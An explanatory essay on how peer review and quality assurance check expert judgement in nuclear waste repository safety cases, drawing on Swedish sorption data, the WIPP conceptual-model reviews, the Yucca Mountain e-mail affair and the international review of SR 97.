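# Peer review and quality assurance as checks on expert judgement in safety cases

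## What expert judgement does in a safety case that cannot be tested

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Much of the evidence usually comes from tests, such as loading a beam or running an engine until it fails. Some hazards cannot be tested this way, so part of the argument rests on expert judgement. Expert judgement here means a value, assumption or choice that a qualified person supplies because measurement is infeasible or cannot settle the matter. Peer review and quality assurance (QA) are two of the main checks on that judgement. Peer review is a documented critique by qualified people who are independent of the work. QA consists of planned procedures and records that should show that people did the work as specified, and that let others trace it to its sources.

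A safety case that cannot be tested is hard to avoid in underground disposal of nuclear waste. In the Swedish design, spent fuel lies in copper canisters deep in crystalline bedrock, with bentonite clay as a further barrier. *Safety assessment of final disposal nuclear waste* (2007), by KASAM, the Swedish government's scientific advisers on nuclear waste, puts the period over which a repository must stay safe at up to a million years. In the United States, *40 CFR § 191.13* (2013), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, uses a period of 10,000 years. The total release of radioactive material over that time must have less than one chance in 10 of exceeding listed quantities, and less than one chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times those quantities.

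Such probabilities come from a performance assessment, in which analysts identify the processes and events that might affect the repository, work out what each would do to it, and estimate how much would escape. *Performance assessment and the safety case* (Galson and Bailey, 2012), a summary of a European research project, describes a safety case as a set of claims about safety with arguments and evidence to support them. It includes the performance assessment's calculations as well as the reasoning about siting, design and management.

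Scientists can measure many parts of a repository, such as the porosity of a drill core, the salt in the groundwater and the rate at which water moves through a stretch of borehole, but nobody can test the whole repository for 10,000 years before deciding whether to license it. Some of the conditions that matter, such as the next ice age or drilling by a society that has forgotten the site, cannot be measured because they do not yet exist. Even today's rock can be only partly inspected. SKI/SSI's *Expert judgements in performance assessments*, the record of a seminar that two Swedish regulators sponsored in January 2000, says that mapping the rock's variability can cost too much or can harm the system being measured. The American rule states that proof of future performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" and requires a "reasonable expectation" instead. Galson and Bailey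 go further and treat dose calculations over very long periods as illustrative.

### Six stages, with judgements at each

*Expert Judgement in Performance Assessment* (Wilmot and Galson, 2000) gives the fullest account of where judgement enters. Wilmot and Galson, both consultants, wrote it for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), which was expecting a licence application from the nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, and wanted a systematic way to review the application's judgements. They divide a performance assessment into six stages.

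Analysts first set the assessment context, which covers the purpose and scope of the calculation and how they will present the results. Every decision at this stage is a judgement, because no observation could settle it. For example, analysts must make assumptions about the people who will live near the site in the far future, whose technology nobody can predict. At the second stage, which concerns the site itself, geologists decide how many boreholes to drill and where, then infer the properties of the rock between them. Drilling more holes helps only up to a point, because too many could give radionuclides (radioactive atoms) a short cut to the surface.

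In repository design, engineers decide how much safety margin to pay for, such as how thick to make the copper, and which alternatives to compare. In its 1996 application for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, the US Department of Energy examined a range of backfill materials, but Wilmot and Galson note that it did not document the consequences of other design changes.

Scenario development comes fourth. Analysts list the features, events and processes that might matter, remove those that seem too improbable or too minor, and usually group the rest into possible futures, such as a glaciation. Each deletion is a judgement, and many rest on a qualitative argument alone. These judgements are unusually consequential because the calculation excludes everything removed from the list.

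In the fifth stage, analysts turn scenarios into models. They must decide, for instance, whether to treat groundwater as seeping through a continuous porous medium or as running along a network of fractures. The data needed to settle this may cost too much to collect. In the last stage, they set the models' parameters, which range from physical quantities such as porosity to computational ones such as the size of a grid cell. Even the physical quantities require judgement, because analysts must decide how far a measurement from one place and time applies to another.

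### Why and how experts judge

Wilmot and Galson sort judgements in two ways, one of which is by the reason for making them. Experts make judgements about data because the alternatives are infeasible, usually on grounds of cost or time. They make judgements about how to conduct the assessment, including which models to use and what to leave out, because there is no alternative. The boundary between these two kinds is blurred. For example, one could measure how much the rock varies by drilling enough boreholes, but the number needed might be so large that the expense makes it impossible in practice.

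The distinction between input values and assumptions is still useful to a reviewer. A computer model has a finite number of input values, and analysts normally keep them in a database with a field for the source, so a reviewer can check them one at a time. The assumptions behind the model have no such list. A reviewer may spot the main ones but relies on the developer to have noticed and recorded the rest.

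The other classification is by method. An individual judgement is one that a member of the project staff makes during ordinary work. A group judgement requires a recorded decision and some collective responsibility for it, so a meeting that only informs people does not count. An elicited judgement comes from a formal procedure in which a facilitator questions selected specialists and records their answers and reasons. In practice, the three differ mostly in the records they leave. Elicitation produces a full record, a standing group keeps minutes, and an individual may write a line in a notebook or nothing.

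Individual judgements that leave no record are the hardest to check. An expert who has made the same choice for twenty years may no longer see it as a choice, and a newcomer may not realise that a routine step matters. Without a record, a reviewer has no stated reason to examine and often no sign that a judgement was made. Asking later helps little. Wilmot and Galson warn that the trail of reasoning is difficult to re-establish if nobody identified the assumption when they made it. The only remaining option is to check indirectly, by having other experts make the same judgement afresh and seeing whether they reach a similar result.

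### How strongly rock holds a radionuclide

Wilmot and Galson illustrate the checker's task with sorption, the process by which dissolved substances stick to mineral surfaces. If a canister leaks, groundwater carries the radionuclides away, and those that sorb strongly travel more slowly and have longer to decay. Modellers express the strength of sorption as a distribution coefficient, Kd, which is the amount held on each kilogram of rock divided by the concentration left in the water. In the usual experiment, a chemist puts crushed rock of mass *m* into a volume *V* of water with a known starting concentration *C₀*, waits, and measures the concentration *C* that remains:

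Kd = (*V*/*m*) × (*C₀* − *C*)/*C*

The experiments for SKB's proposed repository at Forsmark used 4 millilitres of water per gram of rock. If nine-tenths of a radionuclide left the water, Kd would be 4 × 9 = 36 millilitres per gram, or 0.036 cubic metres per kilogram.

Most of the judgement enters when someone has to apply the laboratory value to the bedrock. The Forsmark experiments ran for up to about 180 days, roughly 1/20,000 of a 10,000-year period, and used crushed rock, whereas the rock underground is not crushed. Radium also sorbed about a hundred times more strongly in fresh water than in brine, so the right value depends on which water will be there in the distant future. In *Bedrock Kd data and uncertainty assessment*, Crawford (2010) selected the values for SKB by combining site measurements with published data, and gave each as a best estimate with a range. Crawford stated that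 these were cautious choices for calculating risk, not a true picture of how radionuclides move.

A checker needs to ask whether such a value is reasonable, for example whether it reflects the full range of available data and allows for the difference in scale between a flask and a rock mass. The checker also needs to ask whether the developer should have done the experiment instead of relying on judgement. According to Wilmot and Galson, that depends on whether the experiment would have reduced uncertainty enough to justify its cost, which in turn depends on how sensitive the overall result is to the value.

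Sweden's present regulator, the Radiation Safety Authority, had the Forsmark values checked, and the two questions got different answers. Bertetti (2014), in *Detailed assessment of radionuclide Kd-values for the geosphere*, found the values technically defensible and probably conservative. The correction for crushing is an example. Fine grains expose more surface per gram than solid rock and so hold more radionuclides, so analysts must scale the laboratory result down. In the main Forsmark rock, the finest grains had about 7.6 times the surface area per gram of the coarsest ones measured, which were close to intact drill core. Crawford had scaled the result down by a factor of 32, which understates how well the rock holds radionuclides and so errs on the side of safety.

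Bertetti was less satisfied that judgement should have stood in for data. Groundwater at repository depth contains almost no oxygen, and under those conditions elements such as uranium, neptunium and technetium tend to sorb more strongly. The chemists worked in a nitrogen-filled glove box to imitate this. But neptunium and uranium sorbed only weakly, a sign that the team had not fully established the oxygen-free chemistry, and they had not adequately monitored the variables that would have revealed the failure. Crawford therefore had to rely on published data for technetium and for all the actinides, the heavy elements that include uranium and plutonium. A reviewer who checked only whether the numbers looked sensible could have missed this gap in the experiments. Bertetti acknowledged that such experiments are extremely difficult but still recommended more of them, because these elements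 matter to the repository's performance.

Bertetti also found gaps in the records. Fresh rock surfaces can react differently from weathered ones, so it matters whether the chemists let the crushed rock settle in the water before adding the radionuclides. The main experimental report did not mention this step, although a later document indicated that they had done it extensively. Bertetti called the omission a critical oversight that impeded detailed review.

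### What each check is for

Four of the available checks are easy to confuse, and a Kd value shows how they differ. QA staff would confirm that the number in the computer run matches the one in the approved database, and that the database entry traces back to a named experiment on a calibrated instrument. A technical reviewer, normally a colleague in the same organisation, would compare the experiment with requirements and accepted practice set in advance. Wilmot and Galson treat technical review as one element of QA. Peer reviewers come from outside the work and may dispute the accepted practice itself. They could ask whether a single Kd, which assumes that sorption is reversible and has reached equilibrium, describes the rock fairly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, NUREG-1297, extends their remit to assumptions and alternative interpretations. In an elicitation, a facilitator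 would ask several specialists for a range for the value and their reasons, so elicitation is a way of making a judgement as well as checking one.

Wilmot and Galson add two tools, documentation and dialogue. Documentation provides the record on which the other checks largely depend. Dialogue is discussion between the developer, the regulator and others with a stake in the decision, and it suits questions of value that no technical reviewer can settle. The table summarises how they match tools to stages.

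| Stage | Key tools | Supporting tools |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment context | Dialogue | Documentation, elicitation |
| Site selection | Dialogue | Documentation |
| Site characterisation | QA, documentation | None |
| Repository design | Documentation | QA |
| Optimising the design | Dialogue | Documentation |
| Scenarios: listing features, events and processes | Peer review, elicitation | Dialogue, documentation |
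| Scenarios: screening the list | Peer review, documentation | None |
| Scenarios: choosing which to analyse | Dialogue | Documentation |
| Models: the concept | Peer review | QA, documentation |
| Models: the computer code | QA, documentation | None |
| Parameters | Documentation, elicitation | QA |

Documentation appears in every row, but peer review appears in only three, all at points where a mistake would spread: the list of what might happen, the deletions from it, and the basic concept behind the models. Peer review takes a lot of effort, so reserving it for these points is sensible. But two consultants in a pilot study matched the tools to the rows using their own expert judgement, and they did not test whether each tool catches the errors for which they recommend it. The parameters row does not include peer review, for instance, yet it took an outside specialist to establish how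 little of the Forsmark sorption data came from the right chemical conditions.

### Individual error and shared bias

The checks also differ in the kind of mistake they can find. Bertetti found many apparent calculation errors in the reports behind the Kd values. The errors did not significantly change the recommended values, but they lowered confidence in SKB's quality assurance. These were individual mistakes, which a second person repeating the calculation has a good chance of noticing because there is no reason for both people to make the same one.

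A shared bias is an error or leaning that authors and reviewers have in common. Suppose five laboratories measure Kd on finely crushed rock and none of them corrects for the extra surface. If one misreads a balance, its result will differ from the other four, but the error from crushing is hidden because it affects all five. If sorption rises in proportion to surface area, every value could be about seven times too high, and a reviewer from a sixth laboratory with the same habit would be reassured by the agreement. Such a bias is dangerous only while nobody in the group has thought of it. At Forsmark the chemists knew about the effect of crushing and Crawford more than corrected for it, so it did no harm.

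The lists used in scenario development are more worrying. The American list for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant drew in part on a compilation that SKI had published, and Galson and Bailey report a view in the field that the structured exercises of the 1990s had largely identified what belongs on such lists, with little effort since to build fundamentally new ones. Borrowing makes a national team less likely to omit something that other countries have included. But if the original compilers overlooked a process, later teams could inherit the gap, and comparing national lists would not reveal it.

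An unrecorded judgement can be checked indirectly by having a fresh panel estimate the same value. Wilmot and Galson take agreement between the panel and the developer as some assurance that the original judgement was reasonable. Agreement does help to rule out an individual's mistake, but it is weaker evidence if the panel shares the developer's assumptions. They also point out that a regulator may struggle to find specialists who know enough to serve on the panel and have not already absorbed the assumptions of the assessment under review.

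## Quality assurance and the record behind a judgement

Asking a new panel to re-estimate an unrecorded value takes a lot of time and money. A nuclear QA programme should make this unnecessary by having people record where each value came from as they work. The American rules for such programmes began with power stations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50* requires applicants to build a plant to describe the QA programme that will govern its design, construction and testing. There are 18 criteria for such a programme, according to slides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. *Yucca Mountain* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists design control, document control, corrective action, records and audits among them.

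The safety of a repository depends less on equipment than on measurements of rock and on computer models, so its QA must also cover data and software. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned repository for spent fuel from American power stations, the NRC expected the Department of Energy (DOE) to trace its data back to the original source and explain the assumptions behind its conclusions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico. For WIPP, the *Quality assurance* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires DOE to follow three standards from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers: NQA-1, which has 18 basic requirements for nuclear facilities in general; a part of NQA-2 on software; and NQA-3 on collecting site data.

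These rules change slowly. The WIPP rule in force in July 2026 still specifies the 1989 and 1990 editions of the standards. Appendix B has expanded slightly, and by August 2026 its introduction also covered applicants under Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rules for reactors.

The WIPP rule mentions expert judgement only once, where it requires QA for the procedures used in formal elicitation. According to EPA's *CARD No. 22 Quality Assurance* (1998), DOE stated in its 1996 application that it had identified no expert-judgement activities that required a QA programme. Yet judgements enter a performance assessment at all six stages. QA covers most of them indirectly, through the data, computer codes and reports that contain them.

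### One value from flask to archive

For example, a chemist measuring a Kd, which describes how strongly rock holds a radionuclide, starts with a test plan that sets out the rock, grain size, water chemistry and instruments. Wilmot and Galson point out that many of an experiment's judgements go into this plan, so colleagues should review it before the work begins. They might notice that the plan has no adequate check for stray oxygen, roughly the gap Bertetti found at Forsmark after the experiments were over.

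During a measurement, calibration records should reveal a balance that has drifted or a reference solution of the wrong strength. These errors need to be caught quickly because a site investigator often cannot repeat an observation, even if the report can be corrected years later. A problem of this kind arose at Yucca Mountain in April 2006, when DOE stopped work that used certain chemical standards because its procedures for buying them did not meet its own specifications. Paul Golan, the acting head of DOE's waste office, described the stoppage to Congress that month at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Yucca Mountain* (2007).

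The chemist's notebook records the raw readings, the dates and any departure from the plan. A second person can use it to find a misread figure, or to learn whether the chemist let the crushed rock settle in the water first, a step that the main Forsmark report left out. A technical reviewer then recalculates Kd from the readings and compares the method with accepted practice. This should catch an arithmetic error, and a missing correction for crushing if such corrections are standard. When one person made a judgement alone, the draft report is often anyone else's first chance to see it. Wilmot and Galson therefore want evidence of a completed review before anybody signs, and a file of the reviewer's comments, the replies and any unresolved points.

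Next, someone enters the value in the project's database. If a clerk types a Kd of 36 millilitres per gram as 36 in a field for cubic metres per kilogram, the rock appears to hold the radionuclide a thousand times more strongly than it does. Comparing the entry with the signed report would catch this error, but only if the entry identifies the report. In 1998, DOE found data at Yucca Mountain that it could not trace to a source, and it found more in 2003.

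The value then passes into a computer code. Under the WIPP rules, staff test that the code does what it should and nothing else, and give each version a unique identifier. If somebody later finds a bug, they must work out whether it affected earlier results. Analysts record the input values, code version and run settings for each calculation, so a colleague can spot a run that used an outdated Kd. Archiving does not catch errors on its own, but a later analyst who gets a different answer needs the old code and inputs to tell whether a new assumption or new software caused the difference.

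Auditors check whether people follow these procedures. EPA's auditors at WIPP turned the standards into a list of questions, such as whether staff identify problems promptly, and looked for answers in the written procedures and a random sample of reports. Each departure from a requirement counted as a finding, and a programme passed if its findings were isolated and of low consequence. In January 1997 they audited Sandia National Laboratories, which ran WIPP's performance assessment, and made eight findings, all of which Sandia corrected within 30 days. Such findings show whether people met the requirements, but not whether the numbers are right.

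### Data older than the rules

Scientists had gathered much of WIPP's site data before the rule appeared in 1996. The rule allows four ways to qualify such data, or show that they are fit for use. Outside specialists can judge them in a peer review, other data can corroborate them, new tests can confirm them, or DOE can show that the original team worked under a QA programme equivalent to the current standards.

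DOE mainly used the first and last of these. For each body of data, its staff looked for the earliest date on which the team had suitable controls in place, which they called T=0. Independent review teams also checked packages of older data to see whether the controls at the time had been equivalent. Data that failed this check went to one of three peer review panels, which covered natural barriers, engineered systems, and the waste and its disposal rooms. In April and May 1997, EPA traced a sample of values back to their sources and found all of them traceable and qualified. It had also audited the peer review process and found six cases of missing documents and one problem with the paperwork on panel members' conflicts of interest.

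The four methods offer different protection. Evidence of an equivalent programme shows that the original team kept proper records. Confirmatory tests and corroborating data can expose a misread instrument, but not an error that the new work shares with the old. Only peer reviewers are directly invited to question the approach, and the value of their review depends on whether they see anything to question.

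The rule also requires an account, as far as practicable, of five qualities of the data: accuracy, precision, representativeness, completeness and comparability. For a distribution coefficient (Kd), representativeness is the hardest to judge. DOE replied that assessing these qualities was impracticable. Its performance assessment used more than 1,500 parameters, and to say how good each one needed to be, analysts would have to work backwards from the final result through many interacting processes. It sent EPA a case study on Kds as support. EPA reviewed the data packages and the peer reviews itself, and concluded that DOE had in fact assessed these qualities as far as was practicable.

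### The Yucca Mountain e-mails

The best-documented failure of a repository's QA records began with US Geological Survey (USGS) scientists working at Yucca Mountain under contract to DOE. They modelled infiltration, the movement of water through the top layer of the mountain. Their results were inputs to other models of how the water moved down towards the storage tunnels, where it might damage the waste packages.

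Relations between the scientists and QA were poor from early on. In 1986 DOE stopped USGS work on the project after deciding that the staff did not appreciate the importance of QA. Between May 1998 and March 2000, USGS employees exchanged e-mails that suggested they were getting round the rules. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *E-mails appear to show Yucca scientists planning to make up data* quotes a message in which an employee described keeping one set of files to "keep QA happy" and a second set for the real work. The Las Vegas Sun's *Yucca E-mails* (2005) prints another, from 11 May 1998, about an air-temperature error that had made simulations of the future climate too cool. The writer was tempted to tell the people using the results, but was keeping quiet because they had no way to do it "without looking bad".

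The e-mails came to light because DOE had to publish every document relevant to its licence application. In August 2004 the NRC's licensing board ruled that DOE had wrongly left out about 4 million archived e-mails by people who no longer worked on the project, and DOE set up a team to sort them. That November a team member noticed a series of messages that cast doubt on their author's integrity, and reported them to the contractor that managed the project. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Quality Assurance Weaknesses in the Review of Yucca Mountain Electronic Mail* (2005) found that the contractor held the messages for more than four months without acting. DOE acknowledged them publicly on 16 March 2005.

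The project's rules required anyone who found a possible breach of QA to enter it in a corrective action system. This applied to the people sorting the e-mails too, but their instructions covered only legal relevance. They and the original authors reviewed about 10 million e-mails, but their review led directly to no entries in the system. When the DOE Office of Inspector General drew its own sample from the same archive, it found further messages that should have prompted questions. One suggested backdating a scientific notebook. In another, the sender asked a colleague to "make up something 1 or 2 lines" to describe the methods behind a data package.

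The inspector general's office also ran a criminal investigation with its counterpart at the Interior Department and the FBI, and analysed about 150,000 e-mails. On 24 April 2006 the US Attorney's Office declined to prosecute, partly because it could not show intent. The next day the inspector general, Gregory Friedman, told the House Committee on Government Reform that the infiltration report had not met the requirements for scientific notebooks and that staff had not properly maintained its control files. He also could find no satisfactory explanation for why nearly six years had passed before anyone dealt with the e-mails. *Investigation Finds 'No Evidence' Of Yucca Document Falsification* (Dalton, 2007) says that a DOE report in March 2007 found no evidence that the USGS employees had falsified documentation, and judged that their attitude to QA was not widespread in the programme.

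DOE's technical report of February 2006, which three outside experts reviewed, found no problem with the infiltration rates. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that other data supported the rates and that they were comparable to findings from similar environments elsewhere in the country. DOE still had Sandia build a replacement model, because the original work had not complied with QA requirements. It also had its main contractor and the Idaho National Laboratory examine the original software and data, and asked USGS to rework its own model. It planned to compare all the results and defend one set in the licence application.

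GAO's *Yucca Mountain Project* (2007) gives the agencies' cost estimates, which GAO did not verify. The scientific rework cost about $16 million over two years, including about $10.7 million to replace the infiltration model, and DOE planned to spend a further $5.1 million. Reviews and investigations of the e-mails cost another $4.2 million. DOE's part of this work sampled an archive of about 14 million messages and found seven new issues.

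### A faultless record of a wrong assumption

At Yucca Mountain the numbers seem to have been reasonable, but the records were bad. Records can also be good when the numbers are wrong, which is more dangerous because nothing draws attention to the error. Suppose a test plan for measuring Kd leaves out the correction for crushing, so the reported Kd is too high. The technician crushes the rock as instructed and notes the grain size. The reviewer repeats the arithmetic and gets the same Kd, the database entry matches the report, and the approved version of the code reads the approved value. Every record is accurate, and an auditor working from a checklist would find nothing wrong.

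A procedure can also contain the mistake. In 2003 a DOE audit at Yucca Mountain found that the project had adopted faulty definitions, which allowed staff to use unqualified data. Staff who applied those definitions were following instructions, so the auditors had to question the definitions themselves. Such audits had apparently become less common by 2006. Current and former QA managers told congressional investigators that the project had moved from performance-based audits, which look for technical weaknesses, to compliance audits, which check only whether people followed general procedures. Jon Porter of Nevada, the subcommittee chairman who reported this, openly opposed the repository, but he reported it as the consensus of the QA professionals whom the investigators interviewed.

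A defender of QA could reply that it is meant to leave a record, not to judge assumptions. A later reviewer who knows better could then find the old assumption, change it and rerun the calculation. Some evidence from Yucca Mountain supports this view. In 2003 the NRC examined three of the project's technical reports to see whether a reader could follow and trace their reasoning. Its staff found places where DOE had picked one value from a range without enough justification, and others where it had not explained why the conditions in an experiment represented those in the repository. The NRC could raise these doubts about DOE's judgement because its rules required DOE to give reasons.

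DOE responded in 2004 with the largest review of traceability in the project's history. About 150 people spent eight months and about $20 million on the work. They screened some 110 reports, selected 89 for rework and dealt with more than 3,700 problems. But they left out the reports containing the USGS employees' work because they assumed that those reports already met the standard for traceability. The reports' traceability had been inadequate for years, but DOE checked them only after the e-mails surfaced. It then found that they did not meet the standard, and according to GAO, they needed rework as well.

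Even a careful reviewer might have had trouble checking the infiltration work, because if the scientist did keep one set of files for QA and use another, the official record led to the wrong files. The air-temperature error is a harder case for a defender of quality assurance, because the person who wrote that e-mail already knew about the error but was unwilling to tell the users. A rule about records can require such disclosure but cannot guarantee it.

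DOE judged whether the infiltration rates were right by comparing them with other data and with other scientists' findings, not from the trail of records. But without traceable records, DOE could not defend the original estimates to the NRC, even though it believed them, and it had to pay for new ones. That is a good argument for keeping such records, but a weaker one for relying on them to expose a bad assumption, since a reviewer still has to choose the right report to open and then doubt something that its authors took for granted.

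## How an independent peer review is run

A peer reviewer, unlike an auditor, may dispute the method itself. American repository programmes take their peer review procedure from NUREG-1297, guidance that NRC staff published in February 1988 for applicants seeking to license a high-level waste repository.

The NRC staff recommended using peer review selectively, where an applicant cannot show by testing, an alternative calculation or reference to established practice that essential information or an essential method is adequate. Typical signs are a critical interpretation made under great uncertainty, a novel technique, ambiguous data and test results that nobody can reproduce. They also recommended it where specialists disagree about whether another way of settling the matter applies. The decision to apply a six-month laboratory result to bedrock for 10,000 years would qualify for peer review,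 but the arithmetic behind a Kd would not, because a colleague can repeat it.

The applicant first writes a planning document that describes the work under review, the size of the review group, the fields its members should cover, and how and when they should produce their report. NUREG-1297 also sets criteria for the reviewers' expertise and independence. The group must then evaluate and report on eight matters. The right-hand column below gives a question that reviewers of a Kd might ask about each.

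| Matter to report on | Possible question about a Kd |
|---|---|
| Validity of the assumptions | Does sorption reach equilibrium, as a single Kd requires? |
| Alternative interpretations | Did the radionuclide stick to the rock, or did it form a solid in the water? |
| Uncertainty of the results, and the consequences if they are wrong | How much more would escape if the true Kd were ten times lower? |
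| Appropriateness and limits of the method | Can crushed rock stand in for solid rock? |
| Adequacy of its application | Did the chemists keep oxygen out? |
| Accuracy of the calculations | Does the Kd follow from the readings? |
| Validity of the conclusions | Does the recommended range cover the data? |
| Adequacy of the requirements and criteria | Did the test plan ask for long enough experiments? |

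The last matter allows peer reviewers to conclude that the work met its requirements but that the requirements were too weak.

The group keeps written minutes of its meetings and deliberations. Its final report states what the members reviewed and what they concluded, and every member signs it. Members who disagree can add individual statements. A regulator learns more from five acceptances and one reasoned objection than from a statement that the panel accepted the work. The applicant's QA organisation carries out surveillance throughout the review to confirm that the group is following the procedure. QA staff can establish that the reviewers covered all eight matters and signed the report, but they can't establish how carefully the reviewers considered each matter.

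### Twenty-four models at WIPP

NRC guidance is not binding by itself, but EPA, which regulates WIPP, made the NRC's procedure binding through its own rule, *§ 194.27 Peer review* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Any DOE application must document peer reviews of the conceptual models, the analysis of the waste's contents and the evaluation of engineered barriers, all conducted in a manner "compatible with NUREG-1297". For reviews that predate the rule, DOE must show that the process was substantially equivalent in effect and had EPA's approval. DOE must also hand over its requests for any additional reviews and the replies, which makes an unfavourable opinion harder to leave out. As of July 2026, the rule still specifies the 1988 guidance.

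The largest of the reviews covered the conceptual models, each of which describes how the performance assessment represents some part of the system, such as the flow of water through a rock layer or the effects of a future borehole. Analysts settle the conceptual model before they write equations or choose parameters. According to *Utilizing Peer Reviews in Support of the WIPP Compliance Certification Application*, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) hired an independent contractor to manage its peer reviews. Under DOE's *Conceptual Models Peer Review Plan*, Sandia National Laboratories supplied the descriptions of the models.

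Six reviewers from several disciplines worked at Sandia from April to June 1996. In July they reported that 13 of the 24 models were adequate and 11 were not. According to the panel's own account of its last round, *Conceptual Models Third Supplementary Peer Review Report* (Wilson, Porter and colleagues, 1997), DOE then changed some models, gathered more information and answered the findings. It reconvened the panel in October, the month it submitted its application to EPA. By December the panel had accepted nine of the 11 models, but it still found Chemical Conditions and Spallings inadequate, and it reached the same conclusion in January 1997.

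The Chemical Conditions model depended on magnesium oxide. Decaying waste may give off carbon dioxide, which would change the chemistry of the brine in the repository and let more plutonium and other actinides dissolve. DOE planned to surround the waste with magnesium oxide pellets to absorb the gas, using four times the amount needed. But early tests suggested that a crust might form on each pellet and seal off the inside. In January the panel decided the tests had not gone far enough to rule this out.

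NUREG-1297 acknowledges that peer review cannot make up for missing data, and the panel waited for more results. By April DOE had results from longer experiments and electron microscope images of pellets whose cores had partly dissolved inside their coating. The coating was evidently porous, so magnesium could still get out and react. The reviewers accepted the model, but they still had to use judgement because the experiments had sped up the reaction by using about 100,000 times the carbon dioxide concentration expected at WIPP. DOE extrapolated from these conditions to predict that the first minerals to form would turn into a stable one, magnesite, within several hundred years. The panel found this convincing, partly because the same change occurs in a natural setting in Australia.

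### A different question about spalling

The Spallings model dealt with the possibility that someone in the distant future accidentally drills into the repository. If gas has built up to high pressure inside, it could rush towards the borehole, tear off pieces of waste and carry them to the surface. The panel had found that the model did not adequately represent critical parts of this process.

DOE asked the panel whether the volumes of waste in its application, which ranged from 0.5 to 4 cubic metres, were reasonable. It did not submit a new model or ask the panel to reconsider the old one. To support these volumes, it offered three new calculation methods, a comparison with gas wells in coal beds, and strength tests on artificial waste made from materials such as corroded iron, degraded paper, crushed glass and salt. The main new method gave a volume of at most 0.25 cubic metres.

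The reviewers asked DOE what would happen if the real waste were only half as strong as DOE's lower value for dry waste, and estimated that the volume would rise to about 0.9 cubic metres. They also questioned whether the equations for gas flow held during the first, sudden rush. Allowing for that might raise the maximum to about 0.7 cubic metres. They also doubted DOE's figure for permeability, which measures how easily gas moves through the waste. DOE had assumed a value about 40 times higher than the one it had measured in the artificial waste, and a lower value would make the pressure gradient steeper. DOE replied that at low permeability too little gas would flow to push the drilling mud out of the hole, so no waste would come up. The panel accepted this and concluded that the volumes in the application were reasonable and probably too high, but it still found the model inadequate.

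Both conclusions can be true, since a poor model can still produce a cautious number. But the panel had endorsed the number based on calculations that it had not reviewed as a conceptual model. Wilson and colleagues state that they did not review all the validation material in detail, and that DOE should test the flow methods against experiments if it ever proposed them as part of a new model. The terms of a review therefore affect its conclusions as well as its scope. Someone who read only that the panel found the spalling results reasonable would not know that its answer to DOE's original question was still no, and that DOE obtained a favourable answer by asking a narrower question.

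EPA approved the panel's results when it first certified WIPP, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Spallings Conceptual Model Peer Review Report* (2003), which came from a later review of the same model. Some of the delay was probably due to the timing of the first review, which began only about six months before DOE applied. By then the Spallings model was one part of a large set of linked calculations, and replacing it would have required new software, new runs and another peer review. It was much easier to defend the old volumes. Late reviewers often face this difficulty. They can still get a parameter changed or a paragraph rewritten, but by the time they can ask for a change to the basic approach, making that change takes the most work.

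### The international review of SR 97

At WIPP the developer organised the review of its own models, but in Sweden a regulator requested the review of SR 97, a safety assessment that the waste company SKB published in 1999. SR 97 applied the copper-canister design to data from three Swedish sites. The government wanted it as evidence that the design had good prospects of meeting the safety requirements before SKB began to investigate candidate sites. The nuclear inspectorate, SKI, requested the review with the agreement of the country's other regulator, the Radiation Protection Institute (SSI). SKI drew up the terms of reference and settled them with the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD. The NEA then assembled the team that wrote *An International Peer Review of Safety Report 97* (2000).

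The team's eight members came from regulators, waste organisations, a power company and consultancies in several countries, and included one from the NEA's secretariat. Margaret Federline of the NRC chaired the team. At least two members examined each major part of SR 97. The team sent SKB more than 200 questions at the end of January 2000 and three more sets in February, and SKB answered in writing or at a three-day workshop in Stockholm. Neither SKB nor SKI checked the final report, so they had one less chance to put pressure on the team, but also one less chance to correct mistakes. The report gives only the team's consensus, without individual statements like those under NUREG-1297, so a reader cannot tell whether any member had doubts.

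SKI asked the review team whether SKB's methods could support a credible safety case, whether they dealt adequately with matters such as uncertainty in the data, and whether any major technical problem stood in the way of building the repository. The team agreed to confine itself to technical matters and not to judge whether the repository was safe, a site was acceptable or SR 97 complied with the regulations. When it reported that it had found nothing SKB needed to resolve before investigating sites, it was therefore endorsing only the next step in a long programme.

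Within those terms, the team criticised SR 97 for having no formal screening of the features, events and processes that might create a scenario, and no proper justification for the scenarios SKB chose. The team still concluded that the chosen set gave a reasonable illustration of how the repository would perform, partly because its members knew SKB's earlier work on scenarios. Using that knowledge was sensible, but a reader who had only SR 97 could not have checked the conclusion. The team also found that the diagrams SKB used to organise the processes in each barrier concealed many subjective judgements, and thought this criticism could apply equally to similar techniques in other countries.

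The questions and the workshop brought out some reasoning that SKB had not written down. For example, the copper canisters last longest in water without oxygen, so the reviewers asked whether meltwater from a future ice sheet could carry oxygen down to them. SKB had a range of arguments against this but had not set them out fully in SR 97.

The team's most technical objection was to how SKB chose and used parameter values. For most of the parameters that govern how radionuclides move, SKB had chosen a "realistic" value and a "pessimistic" one, and some of the pessimistic values seemed to come from arbitrarily multiplying by ten. SKB maintained that its calculation overestimated the average dose, but this was not clear to the team. SKB had assumed, without proof, that the dose changes steadily in one direction between the two values, but the highest dose might occur somewhere between them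 or result from an unusual combination of parameters. SKB had adopted the approach late in the assessment, in response to a new regulatory requirement, and had not yet evaluated it. The reviewers could only recommend a better approach for the next assessment.

### Hora's critique of SR 97 and its regulators

The two Swedish regulators also published their own assessment, *SKI's and SSI's Joint Review of SKB's Safety Assessment Report SR 97*, which drew on the NEA team's findings. SSI then asked an outsider, Stephen Hora of the University of Hawaii at Hilo, to examine both SR 97 and the regulators' review of it. Hora had helped to develop formal elicitation methods in the United States. His report, *Expert Opinion in SR 97 and the SKI/SSI Joint Review* (Hora, 2002), focused on how each had dealt with expert judgement.

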